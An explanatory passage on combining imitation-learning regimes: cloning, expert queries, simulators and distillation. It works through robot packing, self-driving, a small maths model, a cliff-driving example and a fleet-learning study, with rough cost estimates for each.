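For the packing arm, cloning alone will probably miss a strict target, because large cloned policies often fail on real robots. Most packing mistakes can be undone, since the arm can pick up a dropped box, but broken glassware can't be. The recordings probably contain few missed grasps. A simulator may model rigid boxes well but soft bags badly. The arm can stop and wait, so an operator has time to answer. These answers favour cloning followed by supervised corrections. A simulator becomes more attractive if the company packs glassware or can spread the simulator's cost over many similar packing tasks.

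A self-driving car's policy cloned from logs can handle ordinary driving, but testing it in traffic is dangerous because the logs contain few near-collisions and a collision cannot be undone. The first rollouts must therefore be in a simulator or on a closed track. A simulator may predict lane-keeping well and still be wrong about how other drivers react to a car that pulls out too late. A person may be too slow to correct a sudden mistake, but a planning program can supply the correction in time inside the simulator.

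The car should therefore learn first by imitating logged driving, then practise in the simulator with a program acting as the expert, and drive on public roads only with a trained supervisor and a separate safety controller. Supervised driving is an expensive way to collect corrections at that stage. If the car needs help once every ten hours and the supervisor earns $40 an hour, each correction costs $400 in wages. The supervisor is there mainly to prevent harm, and the few corrections are most useful for finding situations to recreate in the simulator.

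Suppose a company wants a small language model to solve mathematics problems as well as a large one. It can start by fine-tuning the small model on the large model's answers, then test it on new problems. If the small model does as well as the large one, the company can stop there. If it does worse, the large model's answers probably contain few of the small model's typical mistakes.

A mistake in text is usually reversible, because a later line can correct it or a person can discard the answer. A model that runs commands can do permanent damage, such as deleting files, so it should practise in an isolated copy of the system. The fourth question hardly arises for plain text, which needs no physical simulator. The teacher model can answer in milliseconds, provided its owner permits this use. On-policy distillation is therefore the natural second step, and its cost is mostly computing. At an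 assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the Qwen team's 1,800 hours of distillation would cost about $5,400, while the reinforcement learning run, which scored lower, would cost about $54,000. Reinforcement learning remains useful when a program can check the answers and the student needs to outperform its teacher.

### Using the regimes in sequence

All three examples start with cloning and follow it with another regime. Li and Zhang illustrate why this order can be much more efficient than either regime alone. In their example, a car drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally it moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area that the expert never visits but could easily leave.

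A cloned policy learns about the cliff edge from the recordings, but it gets stuck in the rest area because no recording shows the way out. To avoid this, it would need enough demonstrations to cover nearly the whole slope. A learner that starts with queries and no recordings keeps falling off the cliff, so it learns about the edge slowly and rarely reaches the slope. A learner that starts with recordings of the edge and then queries the expert can drive safely to the rest area, ask once how to leave, and match the expert.

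Li and Zhang's combined algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, considers only policies that agree with every recorded action, then queries the expert as STAGGER does. They simulated a version of the cliff with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states. With 800 recorded state-action pairs, the combined method needed far fewer labels than cloning or queries alone. With only 200 recorded pairs, it still had to learn parts of the edge by falling off. The recordings therefore have to cover the irreversible part of a task before the learner starts to practise.

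On the four walking and running tasks, which are less dangerous, the combination had a smaller advantage. When a query cost the same as a recorded pair, the combination roughly matched STAGGER. When a query cost twice as much, a suitable mixture did better than spending the whole budget on queries or recorded pairs alone.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of a sequence on real robots. They trained policies for five tasks, including packing a phone and its accessories into a box, in three stages. Cloning from demonstrations gave an average success rate of 36.3%. HG-DAgger, with people correcting several robots in parallel, raised this to 81.0%. In the third stage, the robots learned from their own successful runs, and the average reached 97.3%.

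In that last stage, people stopped providing actions. They marked each run as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger. The policy trained only on actions from successful runs. To choose which of those actions to train on more often, the program took the last few seconds before a failure and searched the successful runs for similar moments.

On phone packaging, a fleet of 96 robots raised the policy's success rate from 79.2% to 98.3% (from 95 to 118 of 120 trials) on robots that had not supplied training data. The people who operated the robots remotely succeeded in only 75% of their own attempts. The policy could surpass them because the success labels are a simple form of reward, so this stage is no longer pure imitation. A learner that copied good and bad runs equally would not have had this advantage.

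The fleet's size also mattered. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a smaller fleet produced less. The policy's success rate on phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 86.7% with 16 robots but fell below 79.2% with eight, perhaps because there were too few successful runs to show how to handle each kind of failure.

One day of the 96-robot run produced 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working, and the fleet lost only 1.3% of its robot time. At the packing budget's assumed $20 per robot-hour, the day would cost $13,200, or $1.34 per attempt, excluding wages for labeling runs and resetting scenes. A company whose robots already pack phones for customers would pay for most of those hours anyway.
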